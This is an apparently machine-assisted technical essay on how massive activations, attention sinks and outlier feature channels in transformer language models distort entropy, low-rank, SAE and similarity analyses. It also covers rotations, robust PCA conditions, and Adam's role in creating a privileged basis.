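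The link between norm and entropy is a mathematical necessity. Let $x_1$ be the first token's row and $x_2,\dots,x_T$ the others. Write $N_1=\lVert x_1\rVert^2$ for its squared length and $R=\sum_{i\ge2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ for the total squared length of the rest. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_1$, the alignment of the other rows with the first is

$$\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\ge2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

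which lies between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues states that

$$\sigma_1^2\ge N_1+\alpha R.$$

The proof takes one line. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\lVert Mv\rVert^2$ over unit vectors v, any particular v gives a lower bound. Choosing the first token's own direction, $v=x_1/\lVert x_1\rVert$, gives

$$\sigma_1^2\ge\sum_{i=1}^{T}(x_i^\top v)^2=N_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i=N_1+\alpha R.$$

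The squared singular values sum to $N_1+R$, so the others can have at most $(1-\alpha)R$ between them. With $c=N_1/R$, it follows that

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_{j\ge2}\sigma_j^2}\ge\frac{c+\alpha}{1-\alpha},\qquad p_1\ge p:=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

$$H\le-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

The entropy bound is the largest value H can take for a given $p_1$, which occurs when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This maximum falls as $p_1$ rises above 1/r, so replacing $p_1$ with the smaller number p can only loosen the bound, as long as p is at least 1/r. The published proof instead replaces one term at a time, which works only when p is above about 0.37. This stricter condition makes no difference for massive activations, where p is close to 1.

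Take 1,000 tokens, the first with norm 1,000 and the other 999 with norm 10, all perpendicular to one another. Then $N_1=1{,}000{,}000$, R = 99,900 and α = 0, so

$$p_1\ge\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}099{,}900}\approx0.91.$$

The entropy is 0.93 in natural units, which corresponds to about 2.5 directions. Without the first token, the same matrix has 999 equally strong directions.

The strength of the effect depends on both the norm and the length of the text. If the norm of the first row is ρ times that of each other row, then $c=\rho^2/(T-1)$. The table gives the lower bound on $p_1$ when α = 0.

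| Norm ratio ρ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Two models with identical spikes can therefore show valleys of different depth merely because one of them read shorter texts.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the bounds with measurements from Pythia 410M on 100 RedPajama texts. In the middle layers the two almost coincided, even without the alignment term. They take this as evidence that massive activations are the main influence on the geometry of these layers. It is good evidence about the first singular value, but weak evidence about the other tokens. In the 1,000-token example with a norm ratio of 1,000, the entropy is about 0.015 if all the rows are perpendicular to one another, and 0.008 if the other 999 rows lie along a single direction perpendicular to the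 first. Both values would look like zero on a plot that also shows early layers.

The theorem treats one row as special, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that real models can have several massive rows. They argue that n such rows would limit the effective rank to at most about n. In LLaMA-2-7B it would stay near one because the two spike rows are almost parallel, so the second counts towards α and strengthens the bound.

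### The component is too coherent to be part of L

In the 1,000-token example, the first left singular vector has a 1 at the first token and zeros everywhere else. If this component belongs to L and L has rank r, the first token's row in U has squared length 1. The token-side incoherence condition then requires

$$1\le\frac{\mu r}{T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu r\ge1{,}000.$$

For an L of rank one, μ is at least 1,000, the highest lower bound that the token side can give. It rises to about four million if the long row is nonzero in only one of the 4,096 channels. Even if the other 999 rows all pointed in the same direction as the first, the first row's squared weight in the singular vector would fall only to 0.91, and μ would still be at least 909.

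For a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix, the recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues requires μr to be at most about $14\rho_r$, where $\rho_r$ is an unspecified constant. For μr to reach 1,000, $\rho_r$ would have to exceed 69, but the theorem would then also cover matrices L of nearly full rank, which is implausible. Outlier pursuit has a similar condition on the token side, so it does not avoid the problem. None of these conditions restricts the long row if it belongs to the sparse part.

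The first component of a truncated SVD of a middle layer's activations therefore captures a pattern that robust PCA theory doesn't allow in the low-rank part, L. Explaining a large share of the squared norm isn't a reason to call this component low-rank structure.

### Removing the feed-forward output

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the link by intervention. At a chosen layer, they removed the feed-forward block's update to the first token but kept the attention block's update to that token. All other tokens kept both updates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* supports this choice of target, since it identifies the feed-forward block as the main source of massive activations in Qwen3-4B.

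In LLaMA-3-8B, one such change in the first layer was enough:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Unchanged | First-layer output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the compressed layers | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
| First token's norm relative to the others | about 100 or 1,000 times | at most 2 times |

The paper's text and a figure caption give different values for the unchanged norm ratio. The choice of layer is also a little surprising, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues place the step-up block of Llama-3-8B in the second layer. Removing the first layer's output may therefore work by preventing the first token from aligning with the trigger direction, while leaving the block that writes the spikes unchanged.

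The text gives the entropy values in bits, but the figures show "normalized entropy", and the formula has no normalisation and doesn't state the base of its logarithm. If the ablation removed the compression, as it is supposed to have done, the values can't be in bits. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to 1.4 directions and implies that $p_1$ is at least 0.71, so the ablated model would still be strongly compressed. The result makes sense if the values are fractions of the maximum entropy, log T. For a prompt of 200 tokens, 0.02 would then correspond to 1.1 directions, and values of 0.4 to 0.5 would correspond to between 8 and 14 directions.

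On that reading, the ablated model still uses far fewer than 200 directions. Ordinary tokens seem to share much of their structure even without a large-norm first row, and a low-rank analysis should target this shared structure.

In Pythia 410M, massive activations build up in stages, and removing any one stage undoes only part of the compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore had to intervene at layer 0 and at layers 5 to 7. In Qwen2-7B, they had to intervene at layers 3 and 4. In a separate test on Pythia 410M, they limited the first token's entries to a range from −γ to γ. Narrowing the range raised the entropy and generally reduced the sinks, though the effect on the sinks was less predictable. They also mention exceptions in which sinks persist after the compression is gone.

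The theorem would lead one to expect this difference between the two outcomes. It guarantees low entropy whenever one row is long enough, but it doesn't involve attention. The connection between long rows and sinks is an empirical finding, and experiments on models trained without massive activations test it more directly.

### What one long row does to low-rank measures

The table compares common measures for the 1,000-token example before centring, after centring and after deleting the first row. The number of components is how many are needed to reach a given share of the total squared size.

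| Measure | All tokens | All tokens, centred | First token deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.001 |
| Directions by entropy, $e^H$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 999 |
| Components for 90% | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Components for 98% | 781 | 780 | 980 |

Many papers choose the number of components in this way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines a model's effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to reach a threshold near 100%, such as 98%. In the example, the long first row lowers the count from 900 to one at a threshold of 90%, but only from 980 to 781 at 98%. A higher threshold reduces the effect, but not if the row is long enough. If that row were ten times longer, one component would be enough to pass even 99.9%.

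*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, while models whose activations grew gradually required hundreds at every depth. Llama-3-8B was in the second group, with a largest value of only 30 to 40 in its final layers, although other studies find massive activations in it from the early layers on. The matrices from Llama-3-8B may have contained few or no rows from the beginning-of-sequence token, which would explain the discrepancy. If so, the comparison also shows how much the apparent dimension depends on which tokens the analyst includes.

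Explained variance becomes misleading as well. A rank-one approximation in the example explains 91% of the total while replacing 999 of the 1,000 tokens with zeros. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the general relationship. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Let $w_1$ be the first principal component's share of the variance, and let $f$ stand for the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Then

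$$f_{\text{total}}=w_1 f_{\text{first}}+(1-w_1)f_{\text{rest}}.$$

If the SAE reproduces the first component almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and

$$f_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{f_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The 99.96% figure therefore understates the error outside the first component by a factor of about 890. The same algebra applies to a truncated SVD or any other approximation that fits the first component well.

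Spike tokens can also make an otherwise good reconstruction look bad. The SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reconstruct these tokens poorly. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens are spike tokens, but they account for essentially all of the squared reconstruction error. The published figures exclude them for this reason.

The first token also affects comparisons between layers. The leading directions of two middle layers agree almost perfectly, because both belong to the first token, whose row hardly turns from layer to layer. Across the step-up block, the leading direction changes suddenly, even if 999 of 1,000 rows have barely moved.

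Similarity scores that use the whole matrix are no safer. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers X and Y through the inner products between their tokens. Without the centring, it is

$$\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}.$$

Suppose both layers have row lengths as in the example and a first token perpendicular to the rest, but the other 999 rows may point anywhere else. The numerator is at least $N_1^2$, because the other tokens can't make a negative contribution. Each norm in the denominator is at most $\sqrt{N_1^2+R^2}$. The score is therefore at least

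$$\frac{N_1^2}{N_1^2+R^2}\approx0.990,$$

on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. With centring, the lower limit is 0.988. The two layers could represent the text in completely unrelated ways and still appear almost the same.

A dominant component also makes learned dictionaries unstable. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many different sets of partly aligned features can add up to the same signal along a single direction if their other parts cancel, and each run learned a different set.

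### Centring does not remove the row

Centring barely changes a long row, just as it barely changes a lone spike. In the example, the row's component along its own direction falls from 1,000 to 999, and $p_1$ stays the same to three decimal places. Pooling many texts doesn't make centring more effective, because spike rows still make up the same fraction of the data and so have the same weight in the average row.

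Centring also changes every ordinary token's entry along the spike direction from 0 to −1. This distortion is small relative to a row of length 10. In a ten-token text with the same norms, however, the entry would be about −100, and the nine ordinary tokens would look nearly parallel to one another.

Delisle and Tan still found very large first components in the middle layers after centring their data, so centring is not enough to remove them. They used five million tokens of WikiText in passages of at most 128 tokens.

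| Model | First component's share of centred variance |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

These shares are larger when passages are short. If the component in Llama-3.1-8B came entirely from the first token and every passage had 128 tokens, lengthening the passages to 4,096 tokens would reduce its share to roughly half, which would still be enough to dominate most analyses.

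### What dropping the first token repairs

Deleting the first row before the decomposition largely removes the apparent loss of rank in some models but not in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%. Either that model has spikes at other positions too, or its ordinary tokens have the same direction as the first token.

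The analyst must delete the first token's row from the matrix after running the model. Deleting the token from the input would make the next token first, and in Llama and Qwen models that token would then almost always spike.

Whether the remedy is enough depends mostly on where a model keeps its massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
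|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning | LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In the last group, numbers such as "2" can also qualify, but only in certain contexts such as dates.

In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting the first token leaves a second spike token that keeps $p_1$ high. In the ten-token matrix discussed earlier, the shorter of the two spike rows has a squared length of at least 871,000, while the squares of all the entries outside the four massive ones sum to at most 357,000. After the deletion, $p_1$ is therefore still at least 0.71, whichever of the two tokens has the larger pair of values.

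Newer models can have extra spike tokens whose positions are hard to predict. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that some samples in Qwen3-8B have a second spike token from the middle of the network onward. In samples from The Pile, a large text collection, this token is usually a digit. In WikiText, it is the first content token after a short opening token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks in certain models that differ from the one at the beginning of the sequence. A sink is not necessarily a spike, but a rule that checks only the first position would miss both the secondary sinks and the extra spike tokens.

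Filtering by norm is more general. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded activations with extreme norms during training but didn't publish their cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations in the early and middle layers they tested. This agreement suggests that the large-norm activations are clearly separated from the rest, at least in these layers. On the unfiltered data, the unexplained fraction outside the first component was 92 to 220 times the total unexplained fraction. After filtering, the ratio was about 1.03.

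Rescaling each token's row to a common length also helps, for the same reason RMSNorm does. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the same ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on normalised ones.

Deleting or filtering rows discards everything else that a spike token carries. Delisle and Tan instead subtract each token's component along the first principal direction, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back before passing the result to the model. In the seven models where the most important features had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B also had 33.9% less error outside the first component, while the reduction elsewhere was only between 0.8% and 4.9%.

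This repair also removes the direction from ordinary tokens, so it makes most sense where spikes account for nearly all the variance along that direction. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component accounts for only 11% of the variance, removing it did not make the features more reproducible.

Some effects of a spike token may remain after all of these repairs. *Attention Sinks*, which proposes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, reports that sinks mark a sequence of other tokens with a common direction. That direction would be in the rows of ordinary tokens, so deleting the sink's row can't remove it. Because many tokens would share the direction, it would be a reasonable candidate for L, unlike the spike.

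### Is the compression useful to the model?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the valley has a purpose. They propose that models work in three phases. Roughly the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens. The layers from there to about 85% of the depth mix much less and compress the representations, and the last layers refine them to predict the next token.

Their main evidence is that different tasks favour different depths. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, and the average score on 32 embedding tasks, such as retrieval and clustering, also peaked there. The middle layers outperformed the early and late ones by 10% to 20%. Next-token prediction kept improving to the end. When they decoded each layer directly into vocabulary scores, perplexity fell from above 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last, and for several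 models it fell most sharply in the third phase. They conclude that embedding tasks benefit from compression because it discards irrelevant detail, and that models use massive activations to compress information.

The performance results are useful, but they don't establish that compression makes the middle layers perform well. When a text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, that token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same for every text and can't help a classifier tell texts apart. Whatever makes the middle layers good for embeddings must be in the other rows, and the entropy of the full matrix barely measures their geometry.

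Changes in norms can also explain the third phase. Starting at about 40% to 60% of the depth, the norms of ordinary tokens grow, while the first token's norm levels off or falls. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the ratio of the first token's norm to that of ordinary tokens drops from above 1,000 to below 10. For a text of 1,000 tokens without alignment, this change alone would lower the bound on $p_1$ from 0.999 to less than 0.1. The entropy can then recover even if the ordinary tokens spread over no more directions than before.

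A long first row might still affect the other tokens indirectly, through the attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks slow the mixing of information. In its experiments, changing the second token of a prompt affected the other tokens' representations less when a sink was present. The paper suggests that deep models need this slower mixing to keep token representations from collapsing into one another. If so, sinks should preserve differences between ordinary tokens, which is hard to describe as compressing them.

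The ablation can't show whether the compression is useful, because shortening the long row removes the bound on entropy either way. A better test would compute the entropy of only the ordinary rows at each layer, in both the intact and the ablated model. But removing massive activations can badly damage a model, so its middle layers may still differ for other reasons.

The fall from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B is the most direct evidence so far. At least in the middle of that model, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first row. The other tokens may still be compressed, though less severely, since a matrix with $p_1=0.03$ can have far fewer effective directions than channels. The 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B is more compatible with a functional explanation, unless a few other spike tokens account for it.

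The distinction matters when choosing which layer to take embeddings from. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses Evo, a model trained on DNA, to predict which bacteria resist antibiotics. The study takes its embeddings from layer 10, partly because the largest token norms surge and the effective rank falls at layer 11, and partly for numerical stability. Under the functional account, layers inside the valley would suit this task better. If the fall in rank comes from a few rows with large norms, leaving those rows out might make layer 11 just as usable as layer 10.

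## Outlier features across many tokens and the choice of coordinates

Deleting the spike tokens does not remove the outlier features, because these channels are also large on ordinary tokens. Each such channel is a whole column of large values in the activation matrix, which is hard to classify as either low-rank or sparse. It is a single column only in the model's own coordinates, which an analyst can rotate without changing what the model computes.

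### Thresholds chosen for 8-bit arithmetic

Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier feature as one with a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because 8-bit arithmetic no longer raised perplexity once they used 16-bit arithmetic for every channel with a value of 6 or more. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature.

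Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix, which in many models are mostly normalised values. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the same thresholds to the residual stream and required a channel to meet them in more than 90 of 100 sequences. This difference may partly explain why they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of them a spike channel, while Dettmers and colleagues found at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

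Outlier features appear in more layers and at more token positions as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100% and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. This increase looks sudden when plotted against model size but smooth against perplexity. Zeroing at most seven outlier channels raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%.

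### Dominant dimensions in BERT and GPT-2

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) had described such channels a year earlier in smaller models. It looked for channels whose LayerNorm scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in masked words, has two, channels 308 and 381. On WikiText, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier channels. Zeroing 48 weights in these two channels raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 weights in random channels raised it only to 2.31.

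Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied the effect on cosine similarity. The cosine between two rows x and y is a sum over channels,

$$\cos(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{x_jy_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

so one can average each term over many random token pairs and see which channels contribute most. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single channel contributed more than 99% of the average similarity.

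The same channels distort PCA. In XLNet's final layer, channel 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 channels have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Channel 667 therefore adds at least 32,400 to the average squared length of a row, and the other channels together add about 460, so the uncentred top-component share $p_1$ is at least 0.986.

A channel with a large constant value pushes the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens towards 1 without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dominant channels also varied across tokens by removing them, recomputing the cosine similarities, and measuring how much of the variance in the original similarities the recomputed ones explained.

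| Model and layer | One channel removed | Three channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |

In these late layers, a few channels mostly determined which tokens looked alike. In the early layers they had little effect.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether the model needs these channels. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the channels that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. But each of their tests zeroed one channel in just one of the last four layers, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed each channel in every layer. A model could need a channel in its early layers and hardly use it near the end.

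Some of these early findings probably concern massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel report that the dominant channels respond strongly to full stops and to the first position, where later work found massive activations. In newer models, massive activations and outlier features can also share channels. The GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters in *From Attention to Activation* had an average peak of 56,798 on the first token and 7,051 on the others. The same paper reports outlier channels in the Llama series, in the same positions on every input.

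### The block test on whole channels

The block test compares km, the number of entries in a flat block of k tokens and m channels, with the larger of T and d. A single channel that is large on 6% of the tokens has km = 0.06T, so PCP puts it in S. A channel with constant magnitude on every token has km = T, so PCP puts it in S if the text has fewer tokens than the model has channels. Otherwise, S and the low-rank part tie.

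Variation within the channel breaks the tie in favour of S. For a column x, the ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{\text{cost in }S}{\text{cost in }L}=\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\max(T,d)}\,\lVert x\rVert_2}\le1,$$

and it equals 1 only if T ≥ d and all entries have the same magnitude. If the entries are normally distributed around zero and T ≥ d, the ratio is about 0.8. So PCP favours S more strongly for a channel that varies from token to token than for one that never changes, although the varying channel is the one more likely to carry information about the text.

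Several channels together can give the opposite result. Suppose m channels are equally large on the same fraction f of the tokens, with signs that make the block rank one. When T ≥ d, the block goes to L if mf > 1, that is, if the average token has more than one large entry. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the 10 outlier features of LLaMA-2-7B would go to L if they were all large on the same tokens, and these were more than 10% of the text. For the 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 channels, the threshold is 5%. Six channels that are large on the same 75% of 2,048 tokens in a model with 4,096 channels also go to L, because km is 9,216.

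These thresholds are approximate because real outlier features differ in size and don't all cover the same tokens. But the thresholds show that testing the channels one at a time can give the wrong answer for the group.

### A constant channel is a mean

Recovery theory can't settle where a constant channel belongs, because it is too concentrated for the guarantees on L and would fill a whole column of S. It is simpler to give constants their own term,

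$$M=\mathbf 1c^\top+L+S,$$

where **1** is a column of T ones and c holds one number per channel. The analyst estimates c, subtracts it and applies robust PCA to the remainder.

In BERT, part of this constant is visible in the weights. LayerNorm multiplies each normalised channel by a scaling factor, then adds a bias that is the same for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the scaling factor and the bias both contribute to the outliers, in proportions that vary between layers. Dettmers and colleagues report that almost all outlier features are either entirely positive or entirely negative. This suggests a large mean, but a channel that ranges from 6 to 60 is also entirely positive, and subtracting its mean still leaves large differences between tokens.

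The column median is a safer estimate of c than the column mean when a spike occurs in the same channel. If a channel holds 20 on 1,023 tokens and 3,000 on the first, its mean is 22.9 and its median is 20. Subtracting the mean would leave −2.9 on every ordinary token, an artefact of the single spike.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested mean subtraction by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean considerably improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant channels also vary a lot. In XLNet's final layer, channel 667 would account for half of the variance left after mean subtraction if its standard deviation were about 21.

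### A varying channel can be low-rank structure

Suppose channel j takes a different value $a_t$ on each token, and the other channels don't follow it. Its contribution to M is

$$a\,e_j^\top,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector may be spread over all the tokens, as one would want for L, but its right singular vector has only one nonzero entry.

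The values in outlier dimensions may well describe the tokens. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing outlier dimensions substantially reduces performance, and suggests that they therefore encode knowledge about the task. If a channel records how common each token is, its values form a pattern shared across the whole text, and a low-rank analysis should keep that pattern.

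Such an L violates PCP's channel-side incoherence condition. Outlier pursuit does not require this condition, so it suits outlier features better, as long as enough ordinary tokens contribute to the channel.

Another option is to standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This was the most successful correction that Timkey and van Schijndel tried, and it made the last layers agree with human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Removing the top seven principal components after centring was less reliable and left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor scores.

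After the mean is subtracted, dividing each channel by a constant changes neither the rank of L nor the positions of the nonzero entries in S, but it does change the penalty on both parts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a varying outlier feature the same total variance as any other channel, so the feature no longer dominates the first component. But if a channel's values are small apart from one spike, most of its standard deviation comes from that spike, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary values almost to zero. The analyst should therefore remove spike tokens before computing the standard deviations.

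### What a rotation changes

Rotating channel space means multiplying M by an orthogonal matrix Q. This leaves the singular values unchanged, so entropy, $p_1$ and the error of a truncated SVD stay the same. Only the channel-side singular vectors rotate, and zero entries generally become nonzero.

One can apply such a rotation to a trained model without changing the function it computes. One first merges the learned gains of RMSNorm into the next weight matrices, then multiplies every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by Q or its transpose. QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods for running models at low precision, use these rotations to spread out large values that low-precision formats represent badly. QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$, while SpinQuant learns its rotations.

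The largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B, 2,622 in one of 4,096 channels, becomes

$$\frac{2622}{\sqrt{4096}}\approx41$$

in every channel after a Hadamard rotation. For a text of up to 4,096 tokens, storing the entry in S originally adds 41 to the PCP objective, compared with 2,622 in L. After the rotation both options add 2,622, so a 64-fold preference for S becomes a tie.

The table extends the calculation to outlier features in a matrix of 1,024 tokens and 4,096 channels.

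| Pattern | Cost in L | Cost in S, original channels | Cost in S, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 2,622 | 2,622 | 41 | 2,622 |
| One channel, 20 on 61 tokens (6%) | 156 | 19 | 1,220 |
| One channel, 20 on all tokens | 640 | 320 | 20,480 |

Rotation moves both outlier features from S to L. The constant channel becomes an ideal low-rank part, since all its entries now have the same magnitude and its parameter μ falls from 4,096 to 1. So rotation helps PCP keep channel-wide patterns in L, but it also destroys the sparsity that lets PCP isolate a spike.

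The rotation also changes whether S or L adds less to the PCP objective for the full set of four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. Before the rotation, the 2 × 2 block adds about 85 if placed in S and 3,188 if placed in L. Afterwards it adds about 3,424 in S and still 3,188 in L. L then adds less than S, although PCP reaches an even lower total by dividing the block between them. In a text much longer than 4,096 tokens, S again adds less than L, but S then contains whole spike rows instead of four entries.

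None of this affects outlier pursuit, so only an analyst who uses PCP needs a reason to prefer the original channels to rotated ones.

### Does the model have preferred coordinates?

In theory, outlier features shouldn't exist. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full matrix, so a model could store a feature in any direction as easily as along one channel. A large feature in a random direction would spread over all the channels. Outlier features don't spread this way, so something must favour the standard coordinates.

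They measured this preference with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a row's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of the row's variance. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries raise it. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

To find the cause, they then replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single learned scale, but the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, which counts against the idea that limited numerical precision makes separate channels useful. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared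 in the coordinates that the blocks used when all blocks shared one rotation, but nearly disappeared when every read and write had its own.

By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, but said they had not proved it. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the root of its average squared gradient, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 0.003). SGD moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (2.12, 2.12), and Adam's equal steps along the new axes add up to a move along the original first axis. Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinates, unlike SGD's. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proposes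 the orthogonality of Adam's update as an indicator of how strongly Adam depends on the coordinates.

A direct comparison supports the suspicion. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

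*From Attention to Activation* tested more combinations on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. It introduced OrthoAdam, an optimiser that applies a random rotation to the gradient before computing Adam's averages, then rotates the step back. The modified softmax in the table lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one scale | modified | 140.0 |
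| RMSProp (a relative of Adam) | RMSNorm, one scale | modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one scale | modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale per channel | modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale | standard | 323.0 |

The last three rows weaken the claim that Adam is the sole cause, since changing the optimiser isn't enough to prevent outliers if the normalisation still has a separate scale for each channel or the softmax is standard. These results are compatible with Elhage and colleagues' experiment if Adam and the per-channel scales can each produce outliers without the other.

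The last row probably reflects massive activations. In longer runs of the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis of tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2, but the first token's stayed at 446. This would make sense if the optimiser causes the outlier features and the softmax causes the first token's spikes. A Llama-style model of the same size doesn't fit this explanation. Its later tokens had a kurtosis of 170.0 with Adam and 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone, and only combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax reduced it to 6.9.

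The optimiser may also affect the spikes. In the small models studied in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), ReLU attention and a switch from Adam to SGD eliminated the spikes in the residual stream. The paper suggests that Adam turns shrinking gradients into steps of constant size, so the norm of the affected token keeps growing linearly.

Even if training creates the preference, the model may not need it. *S2D* (2026) calls the extreme magnitudes preventable artefacts of Adam, but maintains that the dominant singular directions are meaningful. Kovaleva and colleagues' results also suggest that individual channels are replaceable. Two published versions of BERT-base have outliers in different channels, with opposite signs. Disabling both outlier channels after fine-tuning on language tasks lowered scores by 9 to 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most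 3.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) makes the strongest case that the coordinates are arbitrary. Across 25 training runs, 12-layer models with 13 different fixed rotations inserted in the residual stream reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different random seeds represented concepts in frames about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. Oskin also trained a model to adopt a random basis, chosen in advance, in its earlier layers without loss of quality. All these models have only about 125 million parameters.

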